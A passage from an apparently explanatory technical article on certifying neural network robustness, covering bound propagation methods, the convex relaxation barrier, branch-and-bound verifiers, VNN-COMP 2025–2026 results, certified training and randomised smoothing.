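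Zonotopes are shapes that can. They express every quantity in terms of shared unknowns e₁, e₂ and so on, each of which lies between −1 and 1. In the example, the inputs are x₁ = 1 + εe₁ and x₂ = 1 + εe₂, so x₁ − x₂ = εe₁ − εe₂. Weighted sums cause no loss at all. For an unstable ReLU, the zonotope method in Salman and colleagues' comparison, DeepZ, replaces the triangle with a band between two parallel lines. The upper line is the same as the triangle's, and the lower one has the same slope. A new unknown, e₃, gives the position within the band:

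h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε/2 + (ε/2)e₃

m = 1 − ε/2 + (ε/2)e₁ + (3ε/2)e₂ − (ε/2)e₃

The margin is lowest when e₁ and e₂ are −1 and e₃ is 1. Its value is then 1 − 3ε, the same as for the triangle.

The two methods agree here because h₂ reduces the margin, so only the upper line matters. For h₂ itself, the zonotope gives a lower bound of −ε, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number, while intervals give the correct minimum of 0. Zonotopes usually give tighter bounds in deep networks, but not for every quantity.

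### Linear bound propagation

CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related methods, also place one line above and one below each unstable ReLU, but the lines need not be parallel. The upper line is again the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is a ≥ αz, which is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 gives a lower bound of 0 on h₂, which is its true minimum, while a slope of 1 gives −2ε. CROWN chooses the slopes by a rule, and its successor α-CROWN improves them by gradient ascent. The search can stop at any time because every slope in the range gives a valid bound.

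The calculation starts from the margin and works backwards. Wherever a neuron's output has a positive coefficient, the method substitutes the lower line, and wherever it has a negative one, the upper line. Eventually only the inputs remain, in an expression of the form c·x + d. Over an L∞ ball of radius ε around the clean input x̂, the minimum of this expression is

c·x̂ + d − ε(|c₁| + … + |cₙ|)

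The triangle calculation above followed the same steps and ended with the coefficients 1/2 and 3/2. The expression equals 1 − ε at (1, 1), and subtracting 2ε gives 1 − 3ε. For an L2 budget, the Euclidean length of c replaces the sum of absolute values.

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, give the soundness proof in a form that fits this backward calculation. Let Fₖ(c) be the true minimum of c·x over everything layer k can produce, and let Bₖ(c) be the verifier's bound on it. The layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a vector b and applies ReLU. Suppose the lines satisfy g·z + r ≤ c·ReLU(z) for every z that can occur. Then

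Fₖ(c) ≥ Fₖ₋₁(Wᵀg) + b·g + r ≥ Bₖ₋₁(Wᵀg) + b·g + r

The first step replaces the ReLUs with lines, and the second uses the bound already proved for the previous layer. The verifier sets Bₖ(c) to the right-hand side, so Bₖ(c) is never above the true minimum.

Current tools still use all of these shapes. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report the results of the field's annual competition in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with case splitting, came first. PyRAT and CORA, which use zonotopes, came third and fourth. NNV and nnenum came next, using star sets, which resemble zonotopes but can also place linear constraints on the unknowns.

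### The linear program and its dual

Linear bound propagation discards one of the triangle's two lower edges at each unstable neuron. Wong and Kolter keep all three edges and look for the smallest margin that satisfies every constraint at once:

- Each input lies within ε of its clean value.
- Each neuron's input is the correct weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
- A neuron that is always on passes its input through, and one that is always off gives 0.
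- The input and output of each unstable neuron lie inside its triangle.

These constraints and the margin are all linear, so this is a linear program. Standard software can solve it, but it has a variable for every neuron, and verification requires a separate solution for each image and each rival class. Wong and Kolter considered this impractical and used the dual problem instead.

The dual uses the fact that true inequalities remain true when multiplied by non-negative numbers and added together. If the multipliers make all the variables cancel, the result is a lower bound on the margin. Any such multipliers are a feasible dual solution, and the bound they give is valid even if a better one exists.

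In the example, m = x₁ + x₂ − h₂ − 1. Adding the triangle's upper edge with weight 1, x₁ ≥ 1 − ε with weight 1/2, and x₂ ≥ 1 − ε with weight 3/2 gives m ≥ 1 − 3ε, the optimal value of the linear program. If we instead give x₁ ≥ 1 − ε weight 1 and compensate by adding x₁ ≤ 1 + ε with weight 1/2, the variables still cancel, but the result is only m ≥ 1 − 4ε. This is the interval bound, so it also corresponds to a feasible dual solution, though not an optimal one.

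Wong and Kolter showed that one backward pass, much like the one that computes gradients during training, produces suitable multipliers. In the example it runs as follows:

1. Start at the margin with the value −1.
2. Multiply by the output weights, 1 and −1, which gives −1 for h₁ and 1 for h₂.
3. Leave the value for h₁ unchanged, because that neuron is always on. The second neuron is unstable and its value is positive, so multiply it by u/(u − ℓ) = 1/2. (A negative value would be multiplied by a slope between 0 and 1, and an always-off neuron gets 0.)
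4. Multiply by the first layer's weights, which gives −1/2 for x₁ and −3/2 for x₂.

The bound is the sum of four terms. The constant in the margin contributes −1. The clean input (1, 1) contributes 1/2 + 3/2 = 2. The budget contributes −ε(1/2 + 3/2) = −2ε. Each unstable neuron with a positive value contributes ℓ times that value. For h₂, this contribution is −2ε × 1/2 = −ε. The total is 1 − 3ε.

The slope for negative values can be chosen freely, and Wong and Kolter set it to u/(u − ℓ) as well. Salman and colleagues show that choosing it by CROWN's rule reproduces CROWN exactly. The dual pass and linear bound propagation are therefore two derivations of the same calculation.

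Both need the range from ℓ to u for every hidden neuron. Wong and Kolter compute these ranges with the same method, one layer at a time, by treating each neuron as the output. This takes one pass for each input value and one for each unstable neuron. They describe this step as the part of their method that scales worst.

### Tightness and cost

| Method | What it records | Bound in the example | Work required |
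|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | The range of each neuron | 1 − 4ε | About two ordinary runs of the network |
| Zonotopes | Dependence on shared unknowns | 1 − 3ε | One run, with a coefficient for every input and unstable neuron |
| Linear bounds | One line above and one below each ReLU | 1 − 3ε | A backward pass for each quantity |
| Linear program | The full triangle for each unstable ReLU | 1 − 3ε | A linear program for each quantity |
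| Exact | Whether each unstable neuron is on or off | 1 − 2ε | Up to 2ⁿ cases for n unstable neurons |

The three middle methods agree only because the example is so small. In larger networks, the linear program is at least as tight as linear bounds computed from the same ranges, and Salman and colleagues measured how much tighter it is. They solved a linear program for every hidden neuron to get the best possible ranges, then another for each margin. The experiments used a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time.

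The table shows some of their worst-case error results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The budgets are in the L∞ norm. The exact solver had an hour per problem and sometimes ran out of time, so some of its results are ranges.

| Training and budget | PGD attack | Exact solver | Best linear program | Fast dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | at least 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | at most 65.70% | at most 75.85% |
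| Adversarial, 0.1 | at least 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | at most 61.59% | at most 71.34% |
| Designed for proofs, 0.1 | at least 13.39% | 14.45% | at most 17.24% | at most 18.32% |

For the first two networks, that computation lowered the upper bound by only about ten percentage points and left it far above the exact solver's bound. On the adversarially trained network, the exact solver proved that at most 34.37% of the test images were vulnerable, while the best linear program failed to certify 61.59%. At least 27% of the images were therefore safe but impossible to certify with triangles. For the network trained for provable robustness, the gap between the two methods' bounds was under three percentage points.

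### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It affects every method that relaxes each ReLU separately, using only the range of that neuron's input. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of a ReLU over its range, so no such method can give a better bound than the linear program with all the triangles and the best ranges. Salman and colleagues also prove that the dual of the relaxed problem and the dual of the original problem with its ReLUs intact both have the same optimum as this linear program, so solving either dual does not improve the bound.

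In the worked example, the barrier is 1 − 3ε. For budgets ε from 1/3 up to 1/2, the prediction is safe, but none of these methods can prove it, however long they run.

The barrier is a property of the enclosure, so how much the barrier matters depends on the network's structure. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that triangles can give exact bounds for any convex piecewise-linear function of one variable if the network is built suitably. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) points out that this fails even for simple functions of two variables, since no ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers has exact triangle bounds. The worked example has a similar problem because its margin is x₂ − 1 plus the smaller of x₁ and x₂.

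### Methods that go past the barrier

One additional inequality is enough to make the bound in the example exact:

h₂ ≤ x₁ − (1 − ε)

The bound h₂ ≤ x₁ − (1 − ε) holds when the second neuron is on, because then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and x₂ is at least 1 − ε. It also holds when the neuron is off, because then h₂ = 0 and x₁ is at least 1 − ε. Substituting the bound into the margin gives m ≥ x₂ − ε, which is at least 1 − 2ε.

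The triangle does not imply this inequality because it relates h₂ only to x₁ − x₂, whereas the inequality uses x₁ on its own. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) strengthens the relaxation of single neurons in this way, and its fast algorithm proved more than the best possible method restricted to triangles. Mao and colleagues use the same kind of inequality to bound the larger of two numbers exactly, where the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1.

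Other methods constrain several neurons jointly. Doing this for every neuron takes a lot of computation, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) does it only for a few. It selects them with rules other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split into cases, since those rules already identify neurons with loose bounds. The remaining neurons keep their ordinary lines. On fully connected MNIST networks, adding this method to the verifier Marabou let it solve 49% more problems and reduced its running time by 17%.

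Joint constraints matter most when perturbations are bounded in L2 norm. Methods that treat neurons separately fit their linear bounds to the box around the L2 ball. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the corners are about 55 times the perturbation limit from the centre.

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with one extra parameter per layer. For example, the function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) has a minimum of −√2, or about −1.41, on the disc of radius 1 around the origin. Over the surrounding square, each ReLU is at most x/2 + 1/2, so the function is at least −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1. On the disc, this gives a lower bound of −1.71. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes but raises the constant from −1 to −0.71, because the disc doesn't reach the corners of the square. The bound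 becomes −1.41, which is exact.

The method is named after semidefinite programming, which is more powerful but much slower than linear programming and can represent such dependencies directly. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and an L2 budget of 8/255, α-CROWN, which uses ordinary linear bounds, certified 2.5% of 200 test images. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5%, taking an average of 73 seconds per image. PGD attacks showed that no verifier could have certified more than 72.5%.

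A small MNIST network, with an L2 budget of 1.0, allowed a comparison with the slower methods as well:

| Method | Certified accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 1.5% | 1.2 seconds |
| Best linear program | 9% | 75 seconds |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% | 2.5 seconds |
| Full semidefinite program | 53% | 0.3 hours |

The limit from attacks was 54%, so the semidefinite program was close to exact. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, and it was too slow for all the larger networks in the study.

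SDP-CROWN's results come from networks trained to limit how fast their outputs change with the input. Without such training, a layer's weights can stretch and tilt the ball into a narrow, slanted ellipsoid, which the 2025 method encloses in an upright ellipsoid that may be far wider. The 2026 version by Chiu and colleagues keeps the slanted shape and adjusts the slopes to fit it. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without such training, it raised certified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

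Even unlimited joint constraints would not make a convex method complete. Mao and colleagues prove this with a network whose first layer maps a square of inputs to a triangle with two thin arms, which end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both ends must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), which the first layer cannot output. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the first layer's outputs u₁ and u₂. This sum is at least 1 for every possible output of the first layer but 0 at (1, 1), so a verifier that encloses one layer at a time in a convex set cannot prove any lower bound above 0.

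Larger output weights can make the error arbitrarily large. Treating several layers together does not solve the problem either, because inserting layers that leave their input unchanged can separate the two parts of the network again. Mao and colleagues formalised all their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They also show that a convex method can become complete if it splits the inputs into pieces that remain convex through every layer. With the tightest joint constraints for each layer, this never requires more pieces in the worst case than splitting with the triangle relaxation, and for some networks it requires exponentially fewer.

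## Certifying larger networks

If a verifier's lower bound on the margin is negative, it can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. Designers can also make the proof easier by training the network so that quickly computed bounds are tight, or by using randomised smoothing, which works on far larger networks but leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

### Splitting the problem into cases

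For the two-neuron network at a budget of 0.4, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.2 on the margin, although the margin's true minimum is 0.2. A verifier can close this gap by treating x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ separately, as in the exact calculation. The second neuron is linear within each case, so it no longer needs a triangle. The bound rises to 0.2 in both cases, which certifies the prediction.

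The same split does not improve the interval bound. Both inputs lie between 0.6 and 1.4, so h₂ can still be as large as 0.8 when x₁ ≥ x₂. Interval propagation subtracts this from the smallest h₁, which gives 1.2 − 0.8 − 1 = −0.6, the same as before. The verifier can get a better bound by splitting the input ranges instead. Dividing each range into k equal pieces produces k² boxes, and the worst interval bound over all of them is 0.2 − 0.8/k. This becomes positive at k = 5, so 25 boxes are enough for a proof.

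A grid this fine would need 5ᵈ boxes for d inputs, or 3,125 boxes for a network with five inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and even halving the range of each would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Input splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs. The verifier PyRAT, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), splits on the inputs for small problems and on the neurons for larger ReLU networks.

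### Branch and bound

With many unstable neurons, a verifier cannot afford to examine every combination of on and off. Most complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits only where the bounds are still too loose:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole input set. If it is positive, the property is proved.
2. Otherwise, search for an adversarial example with an attack such as PGD. If the attack finds one, the property is false and the search ends.
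3. Choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
4. Bound each subproblem and discard those with a positive bound, since they cannot contain an adversarial example.
5. Repeat from step 3 with the remaining subproblems. If none remain, the property is proved.

The result is sound because the subproblems together cover every permitted input. It is also complete for ReLU networks, because a subproblem with no unstable neurons left is a linear program, and its exact minimum is either positive or occurs at an input that the network gets wrong. For example, at a budget of 0.6, both cases of the two-neuron network have a minimum of −0.2, and the input (0.4, 0.4) attains it.

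In the worst case, the number of subproblems still doubles with every unstable neuron. The verifier saves work by discarding subproblems early. If a network has 30 unstable neurons and a subproblem gets a positive bound after ten splits, the verifier has ruled out 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, with one calculation.

The verifier must also make use of the condition that defines each case. Suppose it needs a lower bound on h₂ when x₁ ≥ x₂. The expression x₁ − x₂ can be as low as −0.8 over the full box, because the box includes inputs that violate the condition. β-CROWN, the method behind the β in α,β-CROWN, corrects for this by subtracting a non-negative multiple of the quantity that the condition makes non-negative:

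h₂ ≥ (x₁ − x₂) − β(x₁ − x₂)

This holds for every β ≥ 0 and every input in the case. At β = 1 the right-hand side is 0, the true minimum. The verifier can improve β by gradient ascent, as it does with the slopes of the lower lines. It can also process many subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

Verifiers differ mainly in how they reduce computation. α,β-CROWN adds inequalities that exclude impossible values, and for small networks it can pass the problem to an exact solver. Clip-and-Verify, added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, removes parts of a subproblem that the bounds have already settled and uses the subproblem's conditions to narrow the ranges of inner neurons. Kaulen and colleagues report that this cut the running time by more than half on one class of control problems. NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When it finds that a combination of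 on and off neurons cannot lead to a violation, it records the combination and skips it in the rest of the search. NNV starts with a coarse enclosure and moves to more precise ones, ending with an exact analysis where feasible.

How hard it is to prove a property of a network can depend more on the number of unstable neurons than on the function the network computes. The tool ReluSplitter makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network to have more unstable neurons while still computing the same function.

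### The verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A set of related problems forms a benchmark, whose time limits should total no more than six hours.

A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong one. It gets no points if it runs out of time. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times in 16. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that demonstrates it. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

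The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones, which fewer participants had voted to include. In July 2026 there were 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 problems, and 6 extended ones. The table shows scores on the regular benchmarks, out of 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026.

| Tool | Main technique | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
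| Vibecheck | Several kinds of bound, with branch and bound | not entered | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | Clause learning | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |

α,β-CROWN won both times. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the regular problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, solved 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The penalties cost NeuralSAT third place, since wrong answers on two benchmarks reduced its score there to zero.

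The entry SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a baseline, runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and gives up if none of them settles the problem. The table compares its proofs with those of α,β-CROWN on some of the 2026 benchmarks. Because SuperSimple does no case splitting, the comparison helps to show how much case splitting contributes.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Proofs, α,β-CROWN | Proofs, SuperSimple |
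|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 47 | 139 | 54 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 662 | 418 | 161 |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 29 | 121 | 120 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 33 | 127 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 38 | 139 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 0 | 123 | 0 |

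The zeros make splitting look more valuable than it is, because those three benchmarks exclude images that CROWN or a similar method could already certify. On the aircraft and sentence networks, which allow a fairer comparison, SuperSimple found about 39% of the proofs that α,β-CROWN did. On the malware networks, splitting added only one proof.

Verifiers have also become much faster on the aircraft benchmark. Its networks each have 300 neurons and five inputs. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some problems were never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

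A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to certify. The largest network in the competition, the ImageNet classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, which makes them far easier to prove than properties that allow every pixel to change.

The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller and much harder to verify. Their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input and then apply softmax, so the verifier must enclose functions more complicated than ReLU. The benchmark's designers kept the problem manageable by using only two or three layers and three attention heads, and the resulting networks classify about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. At an L∞ budget of 1/255, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved after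 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but Ladner and colleagues caution that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, since its designers had removed nearly all the images with adversarial examples.

### Training a network for its own proof

For an ordinary or adversarially trained network, many images are usually safe but impossible to certify in a reasonable time. Certified training avoids this by including the verifier's bound in the training objective.

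Training normally reduces the cross-entropy loss, which can be written in terms of the margins mᵢ of the correct class over each rival:

loss = log(1 + exp(−m₁) + exp(−m₂) + …)

The picture of a truck with margins of 1.5 and 3.5 has a loss of 0.23. Suppose an attack within the budget can reduce the margins to 0.4 and 2.0, which raises the loss to 0.59, and interval propagation gives lower bounds of −0.5 and 1.0 on the margins. Putting these bounds into the formula gives a loss of 1.10, called the verified loss. The highest loss that any attacker could cause within the budget therefore lies between 0.59 and 1.10. Adversarial training reduces the loss found by the attack, while the first interval-based methods reduced the verified loss.

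Early interval-based training was unstable, so it began with ordinary images and raised the budget gradually over hundreds of passes through the data. The objective changed along with it:

κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × verified loss

The weight κ fell from 1 to 0 during training, so the network learned to classify clean images before it had to withstand changes. Later researchers shortened this schedule with better starting weights, an extra penalty term and batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. The variant CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and linear bounds for the output, and shifts to intervals alone as training proceeds.

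The most successful methods since 2023 combine adversarial and interval-based training. Kaulen and colleagues describe two of them in their study of certified training. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial and verified losses. With equal weights, the truck would have a loss of 0.85. SABR uses an attack to find a damaging image within the budget, then propagates intervals from a small box around that image instead of the full box. The loss in either method can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so neither is a sound bound. The final certificates remain sound because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately.

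Melis and colleagues replace the adversarial part of the objective with adversarial distillation. They first train a teacher network adversarially, then train a second network of the same design to give attacked images the softmax values that the teacher gives the clean originals. The rest of the objective, the verified loss, uses interval bounds on the second network only, so it does not matter that the teacher lacks certificates. Matching softmax values gave up to 5.4 percentage points higher certified accuracy than matching the teacher's inner-layer features.

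### Why looser bounds can train better

Intervals give the loosest bounds of all the common methods, yet Melis and colleagues note that training with tighter linear relaxations consistently gives worse results. They cite two explanations for this.

The first concerns optimisation. Training makes many small adjustments to the weights, which works best if the loss changes gradually. Interval bounds change gradually, but some tighter bounds jump. CROWN's usual rule gives the lower line at an unstable neuron a slope of 1 if the upper end of the neuron's range is further from 0 than the lower end, and 0 otherwise. A tiny change in a weight can therefore switch the slope and abruptly alter the bound.

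The second is that training changes the network to suit the bound. The two-neuron network gets a poor interval bound because intervals ignore that both neurons depend on x₁. Now take a network with the margin

m = ReLU(2x₂) − 1

At the clean input (1, 1), this network's margin is also 1, and at a budget of 0.4 its smallest margin is also 0.2. However, intervals find the exact minimum here because the margin depends on only one input. Interval-based training favours networks like this, whose bounds lose little precision from layer to layer, but it also makes them less flexible. This network ignores x₁ altogether, and a real network that discards useful information in this way will make more mistakes on clean images.

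The combined methods let designers choose how much accuracy on clean images to give up. Shifting weight from the adversarial loss to the verified loss makes the network easier to certify but lowers that accuracy.

This choice complicates comparisons between methods. Researchers have usually published one setting per method, often tuned by hand, so a new method could appear better because it was tuned more carefully or had a more favourable balance between the two accuracies. *CTBench*, a 2025 benchmark, retrained the main methods under the same conditions. Almost all did better than originally reported, and the newer methods' advantage shrank considerably.

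Kaulen and colleagues compared methods over the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. For each method, they searched for the settings at which neither accuracy could improve without lowering the other. Running a complete verifier on every candidate would have taken too long, so they used a quick incomplete one during the search. They found settings that beat earlier published results on both measures. They also concluded that progress in recent years had been much smaller than claimed, especially at larger budgets. No method was best throughout. SABR generally did better where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP did better where certified accuracy mattered more.

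### Certified accuracy in 2026

For the 2026 competition, Kaulen contributed problems from six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP, which he describes as state of the art. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet consists of 64×64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. All budgets are in the L∞ norm.

| Images and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
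|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2/255, the standard network's clean accuracy is about four percentage points higher than that of the network Melis and colleagues reported, and its certified accuracy is about one point higher.

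A better verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most the share of images left undecided. The standard network at 2/255 is robust on between 66.04% and 72.62% of the images, and the wide one on between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wide network may be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

At 8/255 the verifier settled nearly every image. Even unlimited computing time could not raise the standard network's certified accuracy above 36.83%, because the network misclassifies the other images either unaltered or after a change within the budget. The low figure is therefore due to the network rather than the proof. The most robust adversarially trained network in Bunzel's compilation has more than twice as high an accuracy under attack at the same budget, but its robustness has not been proved. Nobody knows how much of this gap is real robustness that verifiers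 cannot establish and how much is due to undiscovered attacks.

Verification still takes a lot of computing time, even for networks trained to make it easy. Across the six networks, verification timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, and these attempts alone used about 35 days of computing. The competition included 60 of these problems, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them, and no other tool solved more than 33.

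### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from the original network without analysing its layers. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy with the original network and returns the most common class. The noise has mean 0 and the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the share of copies assigned to each class can change only gradually, even if the original network's predictions change abruptly.

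Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the exact limit in 2019, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Let p be the probability that the original network gives a noisy copy of x the winning class, A. If p is more than one half, the smoothed classifier returns A for every image within an L2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The proof asks how many votes an attacker could possibly take away from A:

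1. Let S be the set of all images that the original network labels A. Noise centred on x lands in S with probability p. The attacker moves the centre by a change δ of length r, and wants the noise to land in S as rarely as possible.
2. The network might have any shape of S, so the proof looks for the worst one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests, the worst S of probability p contains the points that become least likely, relative to before, when the centre moves.
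3. For Gaussian noise, this relative likelihood depends only on how far a point lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst S is therefore everything up to some distance c in that direction, on one side of a flat boundary.
4. Before the move, the noise in that direction has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For S to have probability p, c must equal σΦ⁻¹(p).
5. After the move the mean is r, so the probability of S is Φ((c − r)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

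Class A is guaranteed to win if this probability exceeds one half, which happens when r < σΦ⁻¹(p). A network with a flat decision boundary reaches this limit, so p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is 1.16. A change of length 0.5 can reduce A's share of the votes from 99% to no less than Φ(1.326), or about 91%. A change of length 1.16 could reduce it to one half, so the guarantee stops at that length.

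The proof does not depend on layers, neurons or activation functions, so it applies to a network of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter obtained a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5. The original network must recognise noisy images, so designers usually train it on them. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides detail, which makes it harder to keep p high.

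The guarantee is much weaker for changes spread over the whole image. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 values, and changing every value by the same amount gives an L2 length about 388 times that amount (the square root of 150,528). A radius of 1.16 therefore covers an L∞ budget of 0.003, less than one of the 255 brightness steps. For a CIFAR-10 image, the same radius covers about five steps.

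### Confidence and abstention

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on an estimate. The procedure first classifies a small batch of noisy copies and chooses the most common class as the candidate, A. It then draws n new copies and counts how many the network classifies as A. The second batch must be separate because A may have been the most common class in the first partly by chance. The procedure uses the count to compute a lower confidence limit for p, which exceeds the true p with probability at most α, and substitutes this limit for p in the formula.

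If all n copies vote for A, the lower limit is α^(1/n). The table gives the resulting radius for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies, all voting for A | Lower limit for p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius, and each further gain takes about ten times as many runs of the network. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies vote for A, the lower limit on p is about 0.9865 and the radius is 1.11, slightly less than the 1.16 we would get if we knew that p was 0.99.

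The procedure abstains when the lower limit is one half or less. With 520 votes out of 1,000, the limit is about 0.47, which is too low to establish that A would win a complete vote. With 52,000 out of 100,000, it is about 0.515, which is enough for a certificate, but with a radius of only 0.02. Abstention also affects ordinary predictions, because A's true share may be barely above one half near the edge of the certified radius. The smoothed classifier's answer is then still A by definition, but a system that estimates it from a sample may have to abstain.

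A detector's miss rate is also estimated from a sample, but it holds only for the attacks the tester chose. In randomised smoothing, the defender generates the noise that makes up the sample, so the attacker cannot change its distribution. The sample is used only to estimate p, and the proof then covers every change within the radius, including unknown attacks.

A sound enclosure has no sampling error, because the verifier calculates its bounds instead of estimating them. It also certifies the network itself, whereas smoothing certifies only the vote over noisy copies, not the original network's answer on the image without noise. A smoothing certificate can be wrong if the noisy copies happen to favour A, which for α = 0.001 means up to one image in a thousand on average. An attacker who can submit unlimited images might eventually benefit from such an error, but the defender can make that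 very unlikely by lowering α. With 100,000 unanimous votes, lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the radius only from 1.91 to 1.77.

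## Using a certificate to accept or reject inputs

Researchers usually compute certificates for test images whose correct labels they know. A deployed system receives unlabeled images, any of which an attacker may already have altered. The operator can still screen them with a sound verifier, accepting a prediction if the verifier certifies it and flagging the image if not.

### Why no adversarial example gets through

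Wong and Kolter derive the guarantee against misses from their bound on the margins. The correct class of a received image x′ is unknown, so the verifier bounds the margins of the predicted class. If all these bounds are positive for a budget of ε, the network predicts the same class for every image within ε of x′. Any correctly classified image from which an attacker could have made x′ is among them, so the prediction for x′ is also correct and x′ cannot be an adversarial example.

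The argument assumes that distance is symmetric. For cases where it is not, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) has the verifier check the attacker's changes in reverse. For example, if an attacker can insert up to three words into a text, the verifier must check every text that can be made by deleting up to three words from the one received.

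An accepted prediction can still be wrong, because the network may make the same mistake on every image within the budget. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports how often this happens for a network tested on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST, with an L2 budget of 0.25. The table divides the clean test images by whether the prediction was right and whether it had a certificate.

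| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 79.5% | 9.6% |
| Misclassified | 4.1% | 6.8% |

Without any attack, 4.9% of accepted predictions were wrong, compared with 10.9% of all predictions. The screen removed more than half of the network's mistakes. Wong and Kolter likewise found that the images their MNIST network misclassified tended to lie closer to a decision boundary, where a certificate is harder to obtain.

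### Two causes of false alarms

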